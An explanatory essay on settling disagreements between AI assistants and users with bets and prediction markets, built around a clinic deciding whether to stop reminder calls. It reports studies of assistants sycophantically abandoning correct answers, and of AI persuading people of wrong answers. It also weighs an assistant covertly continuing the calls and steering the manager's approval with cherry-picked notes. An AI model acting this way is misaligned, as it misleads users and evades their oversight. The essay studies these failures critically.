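# Using prediction markets and betting to settle disagreements between AI systems and their users

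## The problem: an AI system and its user disagree about a fact

A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so people can read the price as a probability. Gamblers were betting on the choice of the next pope in 1503, and the University of Iowa opened one of the first electronic markets for the 1988 US presidential election. Commercial exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket have since made prediction markets a large business. People mostly use these markets to forecast, but they can also use them to settle disagreements, including a new kind between AI systems and their users. In market arbitration, an assistant and a user who disagree about a fact bet on it, or consult a market, and use the result to choose which belief to act on. The method applies only to beliefs. People still choose the goals, in line with the economist Robin Hanson's slogan that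 we should vote on values but bet on beliefs.

Suppose a clinic manager plans to end the phone calls that remind patients of their appointments. The manager's AI assistant puts the chance that patients will miss more than 15% of appointments next quarter if the calls stop at 0.80, and the manager puts it at 0.30. Both want patients to turn up and staff to have their time back, but they disagree about what will happen. The assistant can drop the point, press it, or keep the calls going without telling the manager.

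### Giving way, arguing, or going ahead

The assistant is sometimes right to drop the point. The manager may know that most of the clinic's patients are regulars who never forget, and an assistant that ignored this would forecast worse. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats deference to users as part of how a model ordinarily revises its answers when given new information. Deference becomes a fault, which researchers call sycophancy, when the model gives a bare assertion more weight than it deserves.

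The training that turns a language model into an assistant appears to make this fault worse. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 snapshots of small open models from different stages of training. When a user objected without giving a reason, models that had only been pretrained on text largely kept their answers, while every model with assistant training dropped correct answers more often. When the objection named a different answer, most of the assistants gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones, so the manager could learn very little from such a concession.

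How often an assistant backs down depends heavily on which model it runs on. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models in 2,310 scripted scenarios. The models abandoned their claim in about 15% of replies, from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. About 96% of first answers to the factual questions were correct, so a model that backed down on one of those questions was usually abandoning a correct answer. A user could not tell from the tone of a reply whether the model had backed down. The models validated the user in 85% of replies but kept their original claim in 65%, and more than half of the replies that contained an apology left the claim unchanged.

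This agreement also harms the person. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three are even. In each round, participants stated a guess and received another triple from a chatbot. Of those who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those whose triples came from a random list regardless of their guesses. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence.

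The mechanism requires no vanity on the user's part. Write h for a possible rule, d₀ for the first triple, h* for the user's guess and d₁ for the next triple. A neutral source draws d₁ from the true rule, while an agreeable one draws it from p(d₁ | h*), the triples that fit the guess. Average over the guesses users might make and the triples they would then see, and the updated belief is

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀),

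which is where it started. Yet each user sees example after example fit, and grows surer of a guess that nothing has tested.

If the assistant argues for its answer, it may persuade the user whether or not it is right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an assistant. Some assistants always argued for the correct answer and others never did. Participants worked out which assistants to trust from learning the correct answers, and hardly at all from the arguments. Without feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the accurate assistant 67% of the time and on the inaccurate one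 21%.

AI systems can be more persuasive than even skilled debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI systems against 56 elite competitive debaters on questions of UK policy. The AI systems moved people's agreement by 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. They also wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had returned for extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. The study measured political attitudes, not forecasts, but if an AI persuades its user by writing more, that is poor evidence that it is right about missed appointments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also warns that models built for maximum persuasion may supply a substantial amount of inaccurate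 information. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product, since instructing a model to fabricate did not make it significantly more persuasive.

The assistant's remaining option is to go ahead regardless. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, which sets out how ChatGPT's developer wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) limits the harm from a model's own errors by having it express uncertainty, stay within bounds and give users what they need to decide for themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the wider rule, that models follow a chain of command, exists because the company values human autonomy and does not want to adjudicate morality for everybody. Besides this argument about values, there is a factual argument against going ahead, which is that an assistant that keeps the calls running is spending the clinic's money on the basis of a probability that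 nobody has tested.

Deferring to the user makes the forecast worse, though, if 0.80 was the better number. And people do overrule forecasts they dislike. The blogger Scott Alexander, at Astral Codex Ten, wrote in 2026 that he had asked two AI forecasting systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI. They returned 1% and 2.2%. His own movement had put its money and energy into such a treaty, and he kept his view, arguing that these systems had no track record on this kind of question. He conceded that this looked bad. He may well be right, but nothing in that exchange could show whether he was.

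### What a bet adds

Around 1651, a group of chemical physicians who were shut out of teaching in the British schools proposed settling their dispute with the standard physicians by a bet. The two sides would divide 200 or 500 poor patients by lot, each treat half, and count the funerals, with 300 florins bet on the result. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) uses this proposal as a model for settling scientific controversies. Hanson complains that academic life rewards people for telling a good story more than for being right, and the experiments on persuasion suggest that this complaint applies at least as well to conversations with chatbots.

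The florins make a careless claim expensive. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, Alex Tabarrok calls a bet a tax on bullshit and expects it to reduce the supply, because people who may have to pay think harder and speak more precisely. The funerals matter because anyone can count them. An assistant that warns only of "a possible rise in missed appointments" can never be wrong, but if it gives a probability of 0.80 to "more than 15% next quarter", both it and the manager can be.

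The economist Bryan Caplan, at Econlib (2017), grants that winning a single bet shows little, but argues that winning ten out of ten almost certainly reflects superior knowledge. (At even odds, luck alone would produce ten straight wins about once in a thousand tries.) Even so, people can ignore a good record. Hanson describes Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist who bet on the weather against a bookmaker that took its odds from the official British forecasters. Over six months he won 80% of about 25 bets a month. The forecasters continued to ignore him, and Hanson asks why the odds that Corbyn's bets had moved should not guide agricultural policy in place of the official predictions. An organisation that wants to settle disagreements by betting has to decide in advance whether the results will guide its decisions.

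Betting can also save a busy supervisor time. In *Of arguments and wagers*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2020) imagines two experts who both want to convince a third person, Judy, who lacks the time and background to follow their arguments. Judy invites each expert to bet $100 that she will take their side once she has heard the whole case. If one declines, she can treat the matter as settled without listening. If both accept, she hears them out. Christiano devised the scheme in 2014 for delegating decisions to very intelligent machines. Unlike the clinic's bet, which is on what patients do, the experts' bets are on what Judy will conclude, which matters when nobody can observe the fact itself.

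### Contract, price, stake, settlement, calibration

Suppose the manager and the assistant can trade a contract that pays $1 if patients miss more than 15% of next quarter's appointments, and nothing otherwise. The assistant thinks the probability of this is 0.80, so it values the contract at $0.80 and expects to gain 25 cents by buying it at $0.55. The manager thinks the probability is 0.30 and expects to gain 25 cents by selling at the same price. Both would expect to gain from a trade at any price between $0.30 and $0.80.

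The stake is what each side loses if it is wrong. The buyer would lose $0.55, and the seller would lose $0.45 after receiving $0.55 and paying out $1. The stake doesn't have to be money. An assistant has no savings, so it might stake play credits or the weight its forecasts carry in later decisions.

With only two traders, $0.55 is a haggled compromise and gives an outsider little information. The price becomes informative when others can trade too. Alexander's FAQ on prediction markets, also at Astral Codex Ten, explains why. Someone who has good reason to put the probability at 90% and sees the contract selling for 30 cents will buy, which pushes the price up, and can expect to profit from buying more until it reaches 90 cents. This works only if correcting a wrong price is worth someone's trouble. The FAQ mentions a market with about $100 in it whose price implied a 25% chance that humans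 would reach Mars by 2024. Alexander thought this absurd but didn't bet against it, because he would have earned only about $33 after waiting a year.

Settlement is the ruling on whether the event happened, after which the losing side pays. At the clinic, somebody makes this ruling by reading the appointment log when the quarter ends. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) stresses that all the earlier steps depend on settlement. Traders price the ruling they expect, so if the ruling is unreliable, the price is too.

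Calibration is a property of a forecaster's whole record. If the assistant has assigned a probability of 0.80 to fifty events and about forty of them happened, it is well calibrated at that level. A single quarter at the clinic can't show this, because even a well-calibrated forecaster will see one in five of its 0.80 events fail to happen. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. If missed appointments exceed 15% in half of all quarters, a forecaster who always says 0.50 will be perfectly calibrated but won't help anyone tell which quarters are more likely to exceed that level.

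### Disputes that need only a check

Many disagreements between a user and an AI system can be settled without a bet. In one example from Alnasser and colleagues' work, a user tells a model that London is not the capital of the UK, which the user could check in an atlas. If the manager and the assistant disagree about how many appointments patients missed last quarter, they can check the booking system. If they disagree about how many extra missed appointments would cancel out the savings, they can calculate it. If the calls cost $2,000 a month and each missed appointment loses $120, the answer is 17 a month. For a dispute over a mathematical proof, they can use a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

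Checking a source is better than betting when it takes less effort and both sides accept the source in advance. The user also has to be able to see the result, because an assistant that only says it looked something up is repeating its claim.

Larger disputes often contain smaller ones that a check can settle. Christiano's example is an argument over the number of trees in North America. The experts split the question by country, then by region, and so on wherever they still disagree, until they are arguing about the number of trees on one hill, which somebody can count. The clinic's records would show how often patients pick up the reminder calls, and whether those who pick up miss fewer appointments. Agreement on those figures might bring the estimates of 0.80 and 0.30 much closer together. The clinic could also copy the physicians of 1651 by stopping the calls for a random half of its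 patients for a month and counting the missed appointments in each half. If the manager has to decide this week, no check can settle the remaining disagreement, because the quarter hasn't happened yet.

### From the dispute to a decision

Using a market to settle the remaining disagreements takes a series of steps, and a failure at any one of them can spoil the result.

1. Sort the dispute. Whether patients will stay away is a question of fact. How many missed appointments an hour of staff time is worth is for the manager to say.
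2. Write the bet. Someone has to decide beforehand whether a patient who cancels an hour ahead has missed the appointment.
3. Combine the bets. The receptionists may know more than either party, and a forecaster who has been right before should count for more.
4. Work out how far to trust the result. That depends on how accurate such prices have been, and on how well AI systems forecast, which at the top is now about as well as the best people.
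5. Resist manipulation. A manager who has sold the contract could ring a few forgetful patients privately. An assistant that runs the booking system could move the number too.
6. Settle the bet, with a ruling from someone whom both sides trust and who has no stake in it.
7. Act on the answer. The clinic needs to have agreed what it will do at a price of, say, $0.60. If the manager then keeps the calls, nobody ever learns what stopping them would have done, a difficulty that returns in full with futarchy, Hanson's proposal to let markets choose policies.

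## Separating disagreements about values from disagreements about facts

If the clinic's manager and the assistant bet on missed appointments, the loser learns that their forecast was wrong, but events next quarter can't show in the same way that the manager was wrong to care about staff time. So before anyone bets, someone has to identify the part of the dispute that events can settle.

Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, proposes separating values from facts in government. Elected representatives would define national welfare, and speculators would bet on which policies will raise it. In his manifesto *Futarchy*, Hanson says the scheme could produce extreme socialism or a minimal state, depending on what voters want and what speculators think will deliver it. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking, in *Systems of governance built on prediction markets* (2023),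 that any decision has to combine what people know with what they want. He thinks institutions are worst at pooling what people know, and he would change only that part.

Monetary policy is one of Hanson's better examples. Economists sometimes disagree about how much unemployment to accept for lower inflation, but in his view they mostly disagree about which policy will produce which result, and they could bet on that. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the related point in *Questions about Futarchy* (2005) that formal decision rules suit institutions whose members agree on goals and need to justify their decisions carefully. A clinic whose staff all want patients to turn up roughly fits that description.

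### A test for sorting the dispute

The manager and the assistant can find out whether they disagree about facts or values by supposing that they both accept the same probability and asking whether they would still disagree about what to do. They should try this with several probabilities. If they would make the same choice every time, they disagree only about the facts, but if they would never make the same choice, they disagree about values and a bet can't help them.

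Suppose now that the calls cost $4,000 a quarter, and that they reliably prevent the loss the clinic would suffer if patients missed more than 15% of appointments. Write L for that loss in dollars and p for the probability that it happens if the calls stop. Keeping the calls costs $4,000 for certain, and stopping them costs pL on average, so the calls are worth keeping when

p > 4,000 / L.

| Value of the loss, L | Keep the calls if p is above | Assistant, at 0.80 | Manager, at 0.30 |
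|---|---|---|---|
| $4,500 | 0.89 | Stop (expected loss $3,600) | Stop (expected loss $1,350) |
| $10,000 | 0.40 | Keep (expected loss $8,000) | Stop (expected loss $3,000) |
| $20,000 | 0.20 | Keep (expected loss $16,000) | Keep (expected loss $6,000) |

Only in the middle row does it matter who is right. At $4,500 both would stop the calls and at $20,000 both would keep them, so a bet between them would be idle. More generally, the gap between 0.80 and 0.30 affects the decision only if L lies between $5,000 and about $13,300. (A market with other traders could still surprise them both. If it returned 0.95, the calls would be worth keeping even at $4,500.)

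The table assumes that both parties use the same L, but they may not. Suppose the assistant has read the clinic's published aims and puts the loss at $12,000, which gives a threshold of 0.33, while the manager puts it at $6,000, which gives 0.67. At a market price of 0.80, both will want to keep the calls, and at 0.30, both will want to stop them. At 0.55, the assistant will want to keep them and the manager will want to stop them. The bet can't resolve this disagreement, and they should use the manager's figure because setting L is the manager's job.

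Parts of L are factual too. The clinic's accounts show how much it loses in fees when a slot stays empty, but not how bad it is for a patient to wait another month.

The test can also reveal that people who are arguing about facts actually disagree about values. If the manager thinks it patronising to ring adults about their appointments, no value of p will change the decision, so arguing about attendance won't settle the disagreement. Hanson suspects that a lot of political argument works like this, because it is easier to dismiss opponents as ignorant than to defend a preference.

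### Cowen's doubt

Hanson's colleague Tyler Cowen (2007), in *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?*, doubts that values and beliefs are easy to separate. He thinks Hanson is too ready to separate facts from the theories and frameworks used to interpret them, and accuses him of seeking "a false precision". He also stresses that democracy lets people express themselves and maintains morale and cohesion, which a device for finding the best policy would not do. He expects betting markets to shape government policy only very partially. Hanson replied that he had never said the separation was easy, and that he agreed about the other functions of government.

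That is a significant concession, but market arbitration requires much less than Hanson's plan for governments does. The manager only has to be able to say "if I believed 0.80, I would keep the calls", which people can do without a theory of facts and values.

Cowen's doubt has more force when the two sides would not pick the same fact to bet on. The assistant counts missed appointments, but the manager may care more about how many patients learn to keep track of their own care once nobody follows up with them. A bet on attendance would then answer the assistant's question but not the manager's. They could write a second contract on the manager's question, but they would still have to make a value judgment about how much each answer should count.

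### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gives a more precise version of the worry. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should require stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk, after Carl Hempel's term for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

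If Rudner is right, a plain yes or no to "will patients stay away?" contains a hidden value judgement. A market gives a probability instead, which the clinic compares with a threshold that already reflects how serious a mistake would be.

Jeffrey (1956) gave a similar answer to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. A batch of vaccine might be likely enough to be free of live polio virus for a vet to use it on monkeys, but not for a doctor to use it on children, so no single verdict of "accepted" can suit them both. Jeffrey concludes that scientists should give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each decide. In the same way, two clinics could use the same price of 0.55, even if one values the loss at $10,000 and keeps its calls while the other values it at $4,500 and drops them.

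Rudner had anticipated this move, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.55 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.55, and so has made a value judgement after all. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, although he counted the objection among the weightiest against his view. Philosophers still argue over whether his reply leads to an endless regress of probabilities about probabilities. In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Henschen thinks it probably doesn't, and that Rudner's defenders have not refuted Jeffrey.

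Betting makes Jeffrey's view more plausible. An assistant that will buy a contract at $0.79 but not at $0.81 shows how strongly it believes the contract will pay out, without accepting any statement about its own confidence. In a similar example from Jeffrey, someone who will offer odds of up to 4 to 1 that the ice on a lake will hold shows a belief of about 0.80, whereas a skater can only step onto the ice or stay off it.

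He also warns that odds measure belief only when the stakes are modest. A person of moderate means who is 80% sure about the ice should happily bet $1 at even odds but might sensibly refuse to bet $1,000. With large stakes, the price partly reflects how much the bettors mind losing money.

### Judgements made before there is a number

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, finds value judgements earlier in the process, where Jeffrey's answer doesn't obviously apply. One is in the choice of a significance level, the statistical threshold a result must meet. For a given experiment, a stricter threshold means fewer false alarms about a chemical but more missed dangers. False alarms cost industry money through needless regulation, while missed dangers harm public health, so choosing the threshold means weighing one against the other.

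Her best example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years. Pathologists have evaluated the same liver slides from the female rats three times and counted different numbers of tumours. They did so for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed among themselves and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after their reading. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is, and calling them all cancerous has the opposite effect.

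The clinic also has borderline cases, such as a patient who arrives 25 minutes late, when the doctor can no longer see anyone. Whoever reads the appointment log has to put that patient in one category or the other. It would help if the reader didn't know what was at stake, but that isn't always possible. For example, the pathologists could recognise livers from the two highest doses because dioxin had visibly damaged them in other ways.

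Henschen suggests counting every borderline case one way and then the other. If patients clearly missed 130 of 1,000 appointments and another 15 are borderline, the rate is between 13% and 14.5%, and the contract pays nothing however the reader counts them. If 40 are borderline, the rate is between 13% and 17%, and the reader's judgment decides who wins. Henschen also argues that the risks of error at these earlier stages add up to the total risk attached to the final hypothesis, so they don't need separate treatment. For a bet, this seems right up to a point, because traders who expect a lenient reader can allow for that in the price. But they will then be forecasting the reader as well as the patients, which gives a worse answer to the manager, who wanted to know about the patients.

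Judgements of this kind also affect how far people should trust the assistant. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument from inductive risk to a contest in predicting people's life outcomes, where the models scored poorly. If researchers wrongly conclude that lives are hard to predict, governments may miss chances to make policy more effective, and if they wrongly conclude that lives are easy to predict, governments may trust algorithms too much and hurt the people they meant to help. A clinic that decides an assistant's test scores are good enough likewise chooses to risk trusting it too much rather than too little.

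### Words that describe and judge at once

Suppose the assistant warns instead that stopping the calls will harm patients. "Harm" seems to be both a description and a condemnation. Philosophers call concepts that combine the two "thick", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* lists "cruel", "selfish" and "rude" among its examples.

Philosophers disagree about whether the description and the judgement in "thick" words, such as "rude" and "lewd", can be separated. Philippa Foot argued that a judgement can follow from a plain description, because anyone who agrees that an act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect has to agree that it is rude. Her critics reply that a person can agree that something is an overt sexual display without seeing anything wrong with it, which suggests that the disapproval in "lewd" comes from something other than the description.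 Many readers also find in John McDowell's work an argument that no neutral description picks out exactly the cases that a thick word covers.

If that last argument holds for "harm", no contract written in neutral terms can mean quite the same as "patients will come to harm". The parties can still bet on a related question, such as how many patients will have their follow-up more than 30 days late, and let the manager decide how much that matters when setting L. But the contract won't cover harms they didn't foresee. For example, a patient whose follow-up is ten days late and who loses sight in one eye won't count, although everyone at the clinic would say this patient came to harm.

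Alternatively, they could bet on whether three named doctors will say at the end of the quarter that the change harmed patients. What the doctors say is a fact, but it depends on their values as well as on what happened to the patients, so the manager should help choose them.

### Choosing what to measure

Even a contract with no loaded words depends on a choice of measure. A count of missed appointments gives a skipped travel vaccination the same weight as a skipped cancer check. The manager may be happy with that, but betting on the count can't show whether it is the right measure.

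A measure can also become unreliable once people start aiming at it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The clinic could cut its rate of missed appointments by dropping unreliable patients. Hanson himself mentions the proverbial Soviet factory that was rewarded by weight and so produced a few enormous nails. Surveys have a related weakness. Gelman notes that if a government judged its policies by how happy people say they are, its opponents would have a reason to say they were miserable. Hanson agreed in the comments. Similarly, if the clinic judged the change by asking its receptionists how well it was going, those tired of making the calls would have a reason to say it was going badly.

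Hanson has several replies to worries about measures, some better than others. Sunil Suri doubted that people could agree on one value. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson replies that consistent choices require putting all values on a single scale anyway. This seems fair, since a manager who turns down the calls at one price and accepts them at another has put staff time and patients' health on the same scale, even if nobody wrote the number down.

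Hanson replies to Suri's point about Goodhart's law by saying that every system has some measure that decides who wins. Democracies use votes, and politicians chase them. This argument has some weight as a comparison between forms of government, but it is weaker at the clinic, where the alternative to a formal measure is a manager who would probably notice if 200 patients disappeared from the records.

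Hanson also considers a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who therefore neglects everything else. He says speculators are different because they only estimate the outcome and put no hidden effort into it, so a welfare measure can safely include things that are hard to measure. He would even include the beauty of city centres, as ranked by independent commissions. His argument works for people who only trade, but the clinic's assistant also books the appointments, so its work affects the outcome, as the teacher's does.

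His most practical suggestion is to improve a measure by arguing over cases, real or invented, in which it leads to the wrong choice. The manager and the assistant could do this in ten minutes before they bet. For example, they could ask whether the manager would be pleased if missed appointments fell to 9% because the clinic had dropped 200 patients. If not, the contract should count dropped patients as well.

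People can also choose a measure that favors the result they want. In Hanson's example, legislators who want a particular road define welfare to include a large bonus for building it, so speculators have to predict that the road will raise welfare. Our manager could likewise declare that ending the calls is worth $20,000 in itself. A manager is entitled to make the decision on that basis, but should say so openly instead of betting on it.

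### When the AI predicts that the user would change their mind

In the hardest case, the assistant disputes the manager's goal. The manager values the loss at $4,500. The assistant replies that a manager who knew what missed appointments do to the clinic's diabetic patients would value it at $20,000. According to the table, the higher figure would reverse the decision even if no one changed their attendance forecast.

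Part of this claim is an ordinary forecast. If the assistant expects three more diabetic patients to be hospitalized each quarter, it can bet on that, and a manager who comes to believe the forecast may raise L without further prompting. The rest of the claim is about how the manager would respond to the facts.

The parties could bet on this too. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the manager reads the notes of twenty patients who missed appointments and then, on a set date, signs a statement valuing the loss at $14,000 or more. (At that value the calls are worth keeping even if the probability is only 0.30.) Whether the manager signs is a matter of fact, just like whether patients turn up. Under rules Hanson proposes, a market could veto a proposal if its prices implied that the proposal would reduce welfare as representatives will define it a year later. Someone who spots a mistake in today's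 definition could then bet that the representatives will come to agree. Hanson also describes Peter McCluskey's idea of having speculators bet on which formula for welfare will best match a random sample of hypothetical choices that juries or legislators make afterward.

But a signature shows only that the manager's mind changed after reading certain notes. It doesn't establish the assistant's claim that a better-informed manager would want something else. Someone chose those notes, and twenty mornings of listening to receptionists on the phone might have moved the manager the other way. Deciding what counts as "better informed" is partly a value judgement, much like choosing a measure. If the contract refers to what the manager would say after learning everything relevant, no event can settle it, because the manager will never learn everything relevant.

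The assistant can also influence the signature. If it buys the contract at $0.60 and can raise the chance of a signature from 0.60 to 0.85 by picking the saddest notes, it gains an expected 25 cents per contract, whether or not those patients are typical. The experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues showed that an assistant can be persuasive even when it is wrong. Even if the assistant doesn't intend to manipulate anyone, training it to win such bets would probably favour whatever wording gets people to sign.

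The clinic can make it harder for the assistant to sway the manager by drawing the notes at random from all the patients who missed appointments, and by keeping the assistant out of the conversation until the manager has decided. A chain of clinics could go further and randomly choose which managers discuss the notes with the assistant. If 80% of those managers signed, compared with 45% of those who read the notes alone, the difference would measure the assistant's influence. These steps would not remove any influence the assistant had already gained over a year of drafting the manager's emails and summarising the clinic's reports.

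Hanson bars his markets from approving proposals that would substantially change how welfare is measured, because speculators would back a policy that raised the official figure without making anyone better off. An assistant does something very similar if it keeps the calls going because the manager will later approve, when its own persuasion will have produced that approval. A high price on later endorsement is a good reason for the manager to spend an hour with the notes, but it doesn't justify acting as though the manager had already read them and agreed.

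Until then the $4,500 figure stands, and the calls stop under either party's forecast. This will sometimes be a mistake, which matters more when the clinic can't reverse the decision. Hanson gives his market in future values only the power to block a proposal, and he admits that even this would favour representatives who know privately how the definition is likely to change. The clinic could use the price in the same limited way. If stopping the calls meant dismissing the two people who make them, a high price could delay the dismissals until the manager had read the notes.

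## Turning a disagreement into a bet, and what one bet can show

If the manager had valued the loss at $10,000, the calls would be worth keeping at any probability above 0.40. It would then matter whether the assistant's 0.80 or the manager's 0.30 was closer to the truth, so the disagreement would be worth betting on. But "patients will stay away if we stop calling" is too vague to bet on, because each side could claim to have been right after the quarter.

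### Writing the contract

A usable contract names an event that someone can observe, a date, a source for the ruling, and a rule for unclear cases. The clinic's might read:

> The buyer receives $1 if patients miss more than 15% of their appointments between 1 January and 31 March. The count comes from the booking log as it stands on 7 April. An appointment counts as missed if the patient cancels less than 24 hours ahead or does not see a clinician that day. Appointments the clinic cancels do not count. If the reminder calls restart before 31 March, both sides get their stakes back. The manager of another clinic decides anything these terms leave unclear.

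Most of these terms are meant to prevent a dispute in April. A patient who cancels an hour ahead counts as having missed the appointment, and so does one who arrives 25 minutes late and goes home unseen. "More than 15%" means the seller wins if patients miss exactly 150 appointments out of 1,000. The wait until 7 April gives the receptionists a week to correct mistakes in the log. The refund limits the bet to what patients do without reminders, which is what the parties disagree about. It also makes this a conditional contract, the kind futarchy depends on.

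The period a bet covers also matters. In August 2005, with oil at $65 a barrel, the banker Matthew Simmons and the journalist John Tierney bet $10,000 on whether the price would average at least $200 over 2010, after adjusting for inflation. Oil reached $145 in 2008, fell below $50 during the financial crisis, and averaged $80 in 2010, so Tierney won. Because they had bet on a year's average, neither the spike nor the crash decided the result. Similarly, one snowy Monday is unlikely to decide a bet on the clinic's whole quarter.

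### Agreeing on a price

Both sides will trade at any price between $0.30 and $0.80. Their expected gains add up to 50 cents at any of these prices, because a higher price only moves money from the assistant to the manager. The bet creates no money, so they can't both be right, and the 50 cents just measures how far apart their estimates are.

Haggling over the price of a bet can hide what the manager and the assistant believe. Suppose the bet pays $1 if the event happens, and they set the price halfway between their stated probabilities. The manager, who is selling, believes 0.30, and the assistant, which is buying, believes 0.80. If both say what they believe, the price is $0.55 and the manager expects to make 25 cents. If the manager says 0.50 instead, the price rises to $0.65 and the expected profit to 35 cents. The assistant has a similar reason to say less than 0.80, since that lowers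 the price. The clinic would then not get the two honest forecasts it wanted.

They can avoid this by drawing the price at random. Each side privately writes down the price at which it would stop trading, and then someone draws a number between 0 and 1. They trade at that number only if it falls between the two written prices. Suppose a manager believes 0.30 but writes 0.50. The draw sets the price, so the manager can't get a better one by exaggerating, and misses every trade between $0.30 and $0.50, all of which looked profitable. The manager therefore does best by writing 0.30. But with beliefs of 0.30 and 0.80, the draw produces a bet only half the time.

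### Whether a stake changes what people say

We have assumed so far that the manager's 0.30 is a sincere forecast, but it may partly reflect loyalty or pride. Perhaps ending the calls was the manager's own idea, and admitting that it might fail would be embarrassing. Political scientists face a similar difficulty when supporters of rival parties disagree about plain facts such as the unemployment rate, and several have tried paying people for accurate answers.

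In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) questioned national samples of Americans about the economy in 2004 and 2008, and offered a random subset $1 or $2 for each correct answer. They measured bias as the share of answers that wrongly flattered the respondent's party minus the share that wrongly made it look bad. Bias was 11.5 percentage points without payment and 6.1 with it. In 2008 they also told a separate, unpaid group that accurate answers were really important. Bias was 3.4 points in this group, 3.8 in the paid group and 9.9 in the group that received neither treatment. When the questions mentioned President Bush, money and the appeal each reduced bias by about half as much, although this difference could easily be chance. If it is real, the assistant should ask the manager what share of patients will miss their appointments rather than whether the manager's plan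 will work.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, also paid people for saying "don't know". Small payments for correct answers and for "don't know" sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans, and respondents often recognised that they didn't know the answer. If a correct answer earns $1 and "don't know" earns 20 cents, guessing pays only for people who think they have more than a 20% chance of being right. A manager who had firmly answered "0.30" but then took the 20 cents would be admitting doubt about that figure.

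Later work suggests that these early results were somewhat high. Graham (2026) reanalyzed 44 American studies in *Partisan Expressive Responding* and found that attempts to make people more candid reduced partisan gaps by about a quarter on average. Paying people for correct answers reduced them by about a third.

Paying people for correct answers changes their answers less when they don't already know a better one. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) asked 1,344 Americans to judge 20 political statements on which only experts knew the evidence. Between 66% and 78% of the partisan differences remained even when the stakes were higher than in earlier studies. The clinic's dispute is more like this than like a question about last month's unemployment rate, since nobody there has seen a quarter without reminder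 calls.

All of these studies paid people for matching answers that the researchers already had. People who distrust researchers may then report what they think the researchers believe, which is one reason to prefer bets on future events. Graham and Yair (2022) offered such bets in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, and most of the Republicans who predicted that Donald Trump would be president apparently meant it. In November 2020, they asked about 930 Republicans who would be president the day after the January inauguration, and 26.6% said Trump. The same people then chose a ticket for a $100 draw that would pay out only if their candidate was president that day, and 20.9% chose Trump. In July 2021, amid rumours that Trump would return to office by the end of August, 14.9% of Republicans with nothing at stake predicted that he would, compared with 14.5% of those randomly assigned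 to choose tickets for a $500 draw.

Choosing a ticket is a bet at even odds, so it shows only which outcome someone thinks is more likely. A manager who put the probability at 0.05 would choose the same ticket as one who put it at 0.45, although the first should stop the calls and the second should continue them. To learn a manager's probability, the clinic needs to offer several prices or draw one at random.

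In the experiment closest to the clinic's bet, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, asked Americans to forecast the next year's inflation, once before the 2024 election and once after Trump took office. Some would receive up to $10 a year later, depending on their accuracy, and others a flat $4. After the inauguration, Democrats without an accuracy payment predicted 14.9% on average, and those with one predicted 6.3%. Comparing the full spread of answers, Rholes and Wabitsch estimate that the accuracy payment removed about 70% of the gap between the parties. It seems to have done this mostly by reducing the number of extreme forecasts, because the medians moved much less. The median forecast was 4% instead of 5% among Democrats and 2% instead of 1.8% among Republicans, which narrowed the gap between the medians by a little over a third.

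Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the gap to cheap talk, meaning answers people give because being wrong has no consequences for them. People might also think harder when they are paid, and the experiment can't fully separate these explanations. Another study, by Graham and covered by PsyPost, examined how partisans rated the economy after the same election and attributed their disagreement to judgement rather than exaggeration.

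The results are a rough guide to what to expect, since a manager defending a plan may not behave like a voter defending a party. If a stake closed a third of the gap between 0.30 and 0.80, about 33 percentage points would remain. Much of the benefit might come from asking the manager for a careful estimate in private, before they have defended the plan in front of the staff. The assistant should record its own estimate at the same time, since assistants often abandon correct answers when a user objects.

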